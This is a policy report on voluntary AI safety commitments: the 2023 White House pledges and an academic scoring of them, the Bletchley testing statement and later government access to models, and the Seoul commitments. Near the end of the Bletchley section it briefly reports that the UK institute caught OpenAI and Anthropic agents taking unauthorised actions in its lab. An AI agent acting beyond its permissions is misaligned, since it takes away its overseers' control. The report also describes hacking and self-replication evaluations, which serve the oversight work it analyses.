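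Neither version defines "overall more powerful", and a new model can be better at chemistry but worse at writing. It is also unclear what date "current" refers to. If it refers to the date of the text, the July threshold stays at about the level of GPT-4, and within a few years nearly every new flagship model exceeds it. If it refers to the date of each release, the threshold keeps rising, and a company that is always slightly behind the leader never has to test anything. The list of named models supports the fixed date, and Davis Wright Tremaine took the scope to mean the next generation of models.

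The September text covers more models but is looser in other ways. Companies need to look for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing must both be consistent with privacy law and contracts, so a confidentiality agreement with a customer could become a reason not to share. The text also adds that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. This suited a group that included companies with few models of their own, but it also made it easier for each company to argue that a particular promise did not apply to it.

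The White House did not specify which wording Apple had accepted. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the government's July text, including its scope.

### How long they last, and who checks

Both versions say the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause sets no end date and doesn't depend on who is president. Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments.

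The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a European or Californian law had ended its promises to the White House. If a law covered only some of the subjects, such as watermarks, it might end only the promises on those subjects, or a company might treat it as a reason to drop the whole list. The clause also uses "intend", which is weaker than "commit", the verb in most of the promises.

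No one had the job of checking whether companies kept the commitments. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of the promises called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The reports under the sixth commitment are about models, so a company can publish all of them without revealing whether it has an insider threat programme. It never has to account to the public or the White House for the eight promises as a set.

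Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove they had done enough, especially on security, where a measure that exists on paper may not work in practice. Even a willing auditor would have struggled to judge this, because the text rarely defines what counts as enough.

### The reaction

Critics, including experts cited in the New York Times story, most often said that the companies had promised to continue what they were already doing. The story described the commitments as largely "the lowest common denominator".

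White House officials conceded to Diamond that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised, that there was no enforcement mechanism and that some commitments lacked detail. But they argued that the list as a whole would raise standards. One official told reporters that it would change what companies did in some cases, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, called it "a first step" and "a bridge to where we need to go".

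Both sides had a point, as outside testing shows. Most of the seven companies already red-teamed their own models, but according to Diamond, this was the first time all seven had committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. In VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, who also wanted Congress to legislate, welcomed that change because the alternative was waiting for problems to appear once the public was using a model. Reed expected outside red-teaming to "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation", which could eventually mean that a government body does the testing.

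## Did the companies keep their White House promises?

The companies kept some of their promises, as far as outsiders can tell. There was no official check, so the evidence comes from journalists, who followed up a year later, and academics, who reviewed what the companies had published. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, did the most thorough review. They scored all 16 signatories and found public evidence for a little over half of what the companies had promised.

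OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The scores measure published evidence of good behaviour, so a careful company that publishes little can score badly.

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as keeping a promise. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase copied from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators, one each for security controls, insider threats and limits on staff access. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores in total.

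Wang and colleagues also wrote a criterion for each indicator. A company gets the point for internal red-teaming only if its documents distinguish internal from external testing and show that the internal work covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. General cloud security doesn't count as protecting model weights, and a bug bounty doesn't count as external red-teaming. They refined these criteria as they went along and ran into disagreements.

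For evidence, Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, usage policies and blog posts. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it found. Only information the companies had released themselves by 31 December 2024 was supposed to count, which ruled out leaks, news stories and outside analysis. Wang and colleagues think this is fairer because each company controls its own score. But it also means a company can't lose a point when a journalist catches it breaking a promise.

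Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole group settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Another pair of scorers could easily have moved a company up or down by several percentage points. A single indicator is worth 3.3 points, the same as the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

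### The results

| Company | Accepted the commitments | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% |
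| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13.3% |

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish material, though the July group had slightly longer. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the seven July companies scored higher because their ordinary business was closer to what they had committed to do.

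Wang and colleagues also found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. These six averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This nearly repeats the earlier finding, because the forum's members are the July group without Inflection. Membership itself also earned points, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence on two of the indicators about sharing information. But removing those two indicators only narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to about 30. The rest of the gap is most likely because the six are large developers that publish long technical documents about their models anyway.

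The averages for the eight commitments are even further apart.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% |

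The 64% score for public reporting combines very different results. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses they considered inappropriate. But only five published safety evaluations that met the criterion, and five published the results of adversarial testing. As Wang and colleagues point out, the market already rewards companies for advertising their models' abilities. The promise might have added safety results to what companies already had reason to publish.

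Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government. Both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Selling AI systems to a government department or testifying to Congress did not count.

No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, partly because the scoring was strict. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI didn't get the point because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and left out its nature, limitations and impact.

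The overall average also depends on how many indicators Wang and colleagues gave each commitment. Public reporting has seven, while rewarding people who report flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much towards a company's score. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

### Figures that disagree

Wang and colleagues report three different averages for the companies' scores. The best one to quote is 53.3%, from the results section of their published conference paper, because the companies met 256 of the 480 indicators in the full table of scores. The paper's abstract gives 54%, and an abstract for the NeurIPS conference gives 52%, which is probably left over from an earlier round of scoring.

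For weight security, the abstract gives an average score of 17% and the results section gives 22.9%. Both say eleven companies scored zero, but the scores in the table cannot produce an average of 22.9% with eleven zeros. The discrepancy comes from Palantir, which Wang and colleagues gave all three points by default in the revised table because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The average is 22.9% with ten zeros if those points are counted, and 17% with eleven zeros if they are not.

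The 17% figure better reflects what the companies did, because Palantir received its points for having no frontier model to protect. Excluding Palantir entirely gives 18%.

The default credit probably explains another mismatch. Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in the text but 46.7% in the table, and the difference is the three extra points. Scale AI's score is 36.7% in the text but 40% in the table, which gives it one extra point for sharing information with other companies. The detailed notes on its score don't include that point. The 44.6% average for the September group is based on the table's figures for both companies. Adobe's 36.7% is correct. These mismatches don't change the general picture, but the scores are less precise than their decimal places imply.

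### Why marking AI content scored 92%

Only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce audio or images, so the 92.2% average does not mean that nearly every company was marking such output.

The commitment has four indicators, so the 16 companies could earn up to 64 points in total. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Nvidia and Salesforce, had no audio or image models, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points by default, for a total of 32. Of the eight companies that had such models, six got all four points, Stability AI got three and Apple got none, for a total of 27. The combined score was 59 out of 64, or 92.2%.

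The eight companies to which the promise really applied averaged about 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. A plausible reason is that six of the eight help to run the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that writes a shared technical standard for documenting where an image or recording came from. A company can adopt the standard without inventing anything. Apple had announced that it would label AI-made images in their metadata, but the scorers found no evidence that it had started. It had accepted the commitments only five months before the cut-off date.

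Giving default points avoids penalizing a company for not doing something irrelevant to it, but the points then look like achievements. Half of Palantir's 14 points were default points, four for marking content and three for protecting weights. Leaving out the indicators that didn't apply would lower the overall average from 53.3% to about 50%.

### What a zero can mean

Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two with outsiders, but it scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators. Its published account didn't show that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, or that the external ones were organised enough to count as a testing programme. Salesforce would have received the same score whether it tested its models thoroughly but described the work briefly, or tested them for very few risks.

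Apple lost points in a similar way. Its technical report described red-teaming by employees and outsiders, but not which risks they looked for.

Companies have the strongest excuse for saying little about weight security, because disclosure can help thieves. Since the scores depend on what companies disclose, a company that kept its weights on isolated machines, gave only a dozen people access and watched those people closely would score zero out of three if it published nothing about these measures, while a company that described all three in a blog post but carried them out sloppily would get full marks. Still, companies could probably have disclosed more than they did, since Wang and colleagues note that at least one had published something on each of the three measures.

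A company that offers rewards for reporting flaws has good reason to advertise them, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero on these rewards, which is better evidence that they neglected their promises than the zeros on weight security. Apple, for instance, had extended its bounty programme to the computer system that runs its AI, but not to the AI models.

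Companies received some zeros because the scoring was stricter than the promise. Nvidia published safety results for its Nemotron model but got no point for safety evaluations, because none of the results concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The White House text allowed companies to leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Nvidia may never have run such tests, but the lack of published results did not in itself break the promise.

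Wang and colleagues also scored each company on its main model without establishing whether the commitments covered that model. For Microsoft, they used Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024. The commitments Microsoft accepted in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and its rivals, so Microsoft could reasonably argue that they did not apply to Phi-4.

A point can also overstate what a company did. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the commitment was to have a detailed testing programme for every major public release of a covered model. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues point out that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of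 child sexual exploitation, but they had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

The scores can be too high or too low, and no simple correction would turn 53.3% into the share of promises that companies kept.

### What journalists found after a year

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment. All except Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers. According to Wang and colleagues, her article showed that the companies had made progress on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research. There was less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

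The University of Michigan School of Information published a harsher verdict from Merve Hickok, a lecturer who works on AI and democracy. Hickok saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products, but thought they were "nowhere near where we need them to be in terms of good governance". Hickok wanted the United States to regulate.

Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's, but the two seem to differ on two commitments. In Wang and colleagues' scores, the same seven companies averaged 76% on public reporting and 57% on red-teaming, the reverse of Heikkilä's order. Most of this difference comes from the indicators. The reporting score includes easy points for describing a model's abilities and its proper uses, so the average is high even though only three of the seven had published results of adversarial testing. The red-teaming score includes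 a difficult point for covering every danger on the White House list, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it.

Transformer, a news site about AI, also looked at the promises after a year and called the companies' adherence "patchy". Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the site that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He judged the companies against the loose wording of the promises, while Wang and colleagues required documents that met their own criteria, which helps explain why his assessment sounds kinder than their 53% average. Transformer's examples were also mostly about the leading companies, which did well in the later scores.

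The White House text specifically mentions the danger that models might copy themselves, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did no specific test, but said it checked whether its models could carry out cyber operations on their own, which might be an early step towards self-replication.

The two assessments conflict over bug bounties. According to Transformer, OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for rewarding reports of flaws, and Google and Meta half marks. For OpenAI, they cited a 2023 company document as evidence that the bounty did cover "model issues". That phrase may cover something narrower than Stein-Perlman had in mind; if not, one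 of the accounts is wrong. Stein-Perlman added that the promise was so vague that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied with it.

Journalists can also use information that companies would rather not publish. Transformer repeated a Washington Post story that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that OpenAI had failed at the process and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, partly because of its report on a later model, o1. OpenAI could have tested o1 well and GPT-4o badly. But no company would announce such a failure in its own documents, so a method that relies on those documents will nearly always miss it. Even the rushed tests may have complied with the commitment, which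 doesn't set a minimum amount of testing.

Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center described a more basic problem to the publication Transformer. When a company said it had red-teamed a model comprehensively, outsiders often didn't know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for.

### Did the promises change what companies did?

None of these assessments can show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies before July 2023, or any company that hadn't signed. Nobody has compared signatories with other AI companies in the way that King and Lenox compared members and non-members of Responsible Care.

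Some of the evidence that earned companies points is older than their promises. The searches went back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed up and well over a year before Apple did. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of its role in a technology task force, which is documented in a source from 2019. That role matched what Salesforce promised, but the company only accepted the commitments in September 2023, so they can't have been the reason for it.

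If Wang and colleagues are right that the July group's business already suited the commitments, the highest scorers were the companies that could keep them most easily. OpenAI's 83.3% would then mostly reflect the kind of company it already was. The low scores are slightly more informative about the promises' effect, because any pressure from a public pledge to the president was not enough to make eight companies publish a bounty for flaws in their AI systems.

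The Frontier Model Forum is more likely to have resulted from the commitments, since the companies had promised to set up or join such a body. But its founders launched it only five days after the announcement, so they must have been planning it already. The talks with the White House that spring may have prompted the plan, or the companies may have made the promise because they were about to fulfil it.

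Researchers could better test whether the promises mattered by applying the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, and to developers such as Mistral and xAI, which never accepted the White House commitments. A large improvement only among signatories would be decent evidence of an effect, but not proof, because companies that chose to sign may have been planning to improve anyway.

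### Better promises

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make future commitments precise, targeted and open to public verification.

A precise commitment would state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. Governments could put the details in an appendix to keep the main text readable. Such commitments would probably be harder to negotiate, since companies may have accepted the 2023 text quickly because it was vague. Detailed requirements can also become outdated, or become a minimum that companies never exceed. But companies do sometimes accept numerical targets, such as the 24-hour target in the EU's hate-speech code.

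Targeting means matching promises to what each company does. All 16 signatories accepted essentially the same eight commitments, although some of them built few models or none. Wang and colleagues suggest writing promises for individual companies, or for all companies with a particular role, such as training models or supplying data. The White House partly took this approach in September 2024, when it announced separate voluntary commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms. If the 2023 commitments had been targeted, Palantir would not have needed to receive points by default for protecting model weights it didn't have.

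Wang and colleagues want companies to report regularly, in a standard format, on what they have done about each promise, so that the public can check. At least eight signatories had already published some account of their progress, but in their own terms. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues thought Anthropic's page had the best format, because it listed each of the company's voluntary commitments beside the actions it had taken, but they did not certify that Anthropic had met them all.

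In reports like these, a company that had done nothing about a promise would have to leave a visible gap or lie. But the reports would still be the company's own account, and could describe an insider threat programme without revealing that it barely functions, just as a blog post can. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". For weight security, an outside inspector could examine a company's protections in private and publish only whether they were good enough, which would inform the public without helping thieves.

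## What was agreed at Bletchley Park about testing models before release, and was it done?

On the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies backed a statement about testing new models together, before and after release. Governments offered to do some of the outside testing themselves, but the statement didn't oblige any company to hand over a model. Developers gave the British institute little early access at first and much more by 2026. That year, the White House showed that it could interrupt the arrangement with a request.

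### Three documents that people confuse

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, according to UK AISI, the British AI institute. No company signed it. The declaration assigns developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which includes testing them.

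The Bletchley testing agreement is recorded in the chair's statement on safety testing of 2 November, which is separate from the declaration. Britain, as chair, wrote the statement to record what the participants had "recognised". The companies listed were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (listed twice, once as Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese vice minister had signed the declaration the day before, but China was absent from the testing session and did not put its name to the statement, Rappler reported.

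The companies published their own safety policies on 27 October, before the summit, at the request of Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The policies covered safety in general, including outside testing.

### What the testing statement left open

Most of the definite plans in the statement are for governments, which would invest in their own ability to test models, work towards shared methods and, if it was safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used. The UK government recorded that developers had a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", and that they shared governments' ambition to put the outcomes of the session into practice.

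The statement leaves out much of what testers need. It doesn't specify whether they would get the finished model or an early version, whether its safeguards would be on or off, or how many days they would have. It gives them no power to delay a release and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Suppose a company lends an institute its new model on a Thursday and plans to launch it on Monday. If the testers discover on Sunday that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack, the company could still launch on Monday without contradicting the statement.

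In the statement, governments also recognised their role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". That gave Britain a clear role with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and a much weaker one with OpenAI or Anthropic. Governments of countries where people only used a model kept their existing responsibility to protect their citizens, but the statement gave them no claim to see the model early.

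In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described something firmer, saying that governments and companies would test new models together "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The chair's statement contains no such agreement. If the companies did agree, they did so privately at the summit, and outsiders can't tell what the agreement covered. The word "deepen" implies that the UK already had some access before the summit.

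The companies' published comments were warm and general. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with the new institute, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see it launch. Neither mentioned giving the institute a model. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned in the same press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

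### How the companies' policies scored

Donelan's request covered nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance which dangerous abilities to watch for and when to slow down or pause. Six companies published policies on 27 October. The government had also asked a seventh, Inflection, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) by MIRI, a research institute that works on extreme risks from AI. MIRI thought most of the requests were fine but that company policies could not address some of the most important priorities.

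On the same day, the government issued its own list of 42 good practices in the nine areas. Companies did not have to follow them. The list was a "point of reference", according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared the policies with the list in a rapid review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Fifteen people took part, including specialists in AI regulation, security and forecasting. A company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it possibly met and none for the rest, up to a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

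| Company | Score | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Had not published a scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Securing model weights and preventing misuse |

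The three companies in the middle are practically tied. The gap between 75% and 74% is about one point out of 84, so a single "maybe" could account for it. Because a "maybe" earns half credit, a company that got one on all 42 practices would score 50% without clearly meeting any of them. Anthropic therefore clearly met at most 82% of the practices, and fewer if any of its points came from a "maybe".

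These scores rate documents, as do the later White House scores from Wang and colleagues. Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about its users' data. Meta scored badly on securing model weights largely because it releases its weights publicly, a practice that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge is the subject of emotive debate. The government also published its 42 practices on the same day as the companies' policies, so the companies may have written their answers without seeing the final list.

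The review is more useful on what all six companies had in common. None invited outsiders to assess its training data, and none had prepared to withdraw a model rapidly if people seriously misused it. All six met the standard for conducting safety research, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected was too vague for any company to fail. No company did particularly well on sharing information with governments, which the testing agreement reached a few days later would depend on.

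### Testing in 2024

In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four leading developers it examined had not let the British institute test their models before release. The three were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story. The fourth, Google DeepMind, had given early access. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model open to the public, without leaving time for British testing.

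Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". His objection has some merit. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers can have either the final version for a few days or an earlier version for longer. Each extra week of testing also shortens the company's lead over its rivals by a week. But these difficulties were just as foreseeable in November 2023, when Anthropic backed the statement.

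The three companies had broken the promise Sunak described in his speech, but they probably had not broken the agreement described in the chair's statement, which set no deadline and left each government to arrange evaluations of models made in its own country. In 2024 UK AISI wrote that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which is closer to the chair's statement than to the speech.

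Britain and the US agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. In August the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for "formal collaboration on AI safety research, testing and evaluation", as quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. These were more concrete than the Bletchley statement because each was between a named company and a named tester. They provided for access to new models before and after release, according to the Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. They were memorandums of understanding, which usually create no legal duties.

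Late in 2024, the British and American institutes used this access to jointly test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They assessed the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published a report on each model. Both companies had been on Politico's list in April, so access had improved quickly.

### One test in detail

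In April 2026, the British institute published an evaluation of how well a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could hack. Its testers had built a simulated computer network and a 32-step attack on it. A model that can't complete one of the steps fails, even if it is good at the rest. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

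An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate of three in ten can pose a serious risk. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The 30% is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it.

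The public learned something from the result that it could not have learned by using Mythos, because Anthropic restricted the model to approved partners. It is harder to know whether the test affected any of Anthropic's decisions. The institute could publish a worrying result but had no power to stop a model's release.

### Which companies give access now, and on what terms

The US institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Including its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it then had agreements with five of the nine companies that had backed the Bletchley statement. MeriTalk reported that the centre had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's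 priorities.

Under the new agreements, the centre can evaluate models before release and again afterwards. Developers may also give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, but the word "may" leaves that decision to them. These versions matter because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to explain how to make one, and a tester who sees only the refusals can't find out what the model would do without safeguards.

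In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader scheme for vetting the most advanced models for national security risks. It is also voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Officials were to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

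Thirty days is an improvement on the Bletchley statement, which gave no number, but it is a maximum. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the order sets no timetable for the government's response and that developers would see the results only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore wait a month and learn very little about what the testers found. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

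The American centre was poorly equipped for this work. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By November, the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would politicise the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

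The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. Without those reports, outsiders can know that a company has an agreement but not whether the centre tested a particular model, for how long, or what it found.

### The model that Britain did not get

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving the British institute access, though it did give access to comparable US organisations. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called this the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That can't be literally true if Politico was right about Claude 3, but it may well have been the first time since early access became normal.

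On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. An official said the purpose was to make sure American systems were secure first, and explained the request partly by saying "they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Ruberry (2026) had earlier written in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had "declined" to submit its latest model, which made it look like the company's own choice. Anthropic's launch announcement had mentioned that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access.

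It still isn't clear how much of the decision was Anthropic's. The same official said that reviewing models first had been US policy for "every new frontier model", yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at about the time Mythos 5.1 came out. The Americans may have already finished reviewing Astra, or they may have been more worried about Mythos. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but Stan names only Mythos 5.1.

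On 12 October, the British government announced that it would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

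### Has access become routine?

There is a decent case that the testing agreed at Bletchley Park has been done. In April 2024, Google DeepMind was the only one of four leading developers to give the British institute a model before release. Two years later, five developers had agreements with the American centre, and one missed British test made international news. Companies also kept submitting models to testers who had embarrassed them. The British institute caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its lab in August 2026, and tested GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards.

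The objection is that the companies still choose which models to submit, when, and in what form. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. Nothing agreed since Bletchley has changed this. The Seoul commitments mention home governments only as one possible outside evaluator. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord signed in September 2026 that is also voluntary.

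Both descriptions are accurate, but the objection leaves out that a government, not a company, interrupted the testing in the Mythos episode. The Bletchley statement gave Britain little basis for complaint because it left the evaluation of American models to the United States. At most, Britain could have cited the plan to share results with countries where a model would be used.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects this to continue because the US government increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on Britain's AI testing institute for more than the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a loss for safety in general because the British testing institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. If both are right, the body best able to test frontier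 models is in a country that makes few of them and can't count on getting access to the rest.

Compulsory testing would solve only part of this problem. Britain could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it there, but such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to a set of American organisations.

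## What did companies promise at the Seoul summit?

Six months after the Bletchley agreement on who should test new models, companies at the Seoul summit made promises about what they would do with the test results. In the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, though not all of them did.

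### The eight paragraphs

The main part of the text has eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Managing risk | II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model is |
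| Managing risk | III | Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds |
| Managing risk | IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it |
| Managing risk | V | Keep investing in their ability to do all of this |
| Accountability | VI | Follow paragraphs I to V, and assign people and resources to the job |
| Transparency | VII | Tell the public how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions |
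| Transparency | VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |

Paragraphs II to IV together form what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments", in which a company takes a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Deciding early matters because a finished model is worth a lot of money, and executives with a rival's launch a week away are badly placed to judge how much risk is acceptable.

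Companies can define their thresholds in several ways. A risk threshold sets a limit on the risk of harm, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as guiding a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent. Companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which are easier to test, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cautioned that it was unclear whether capability thresholds keep risk to an acceptable level.

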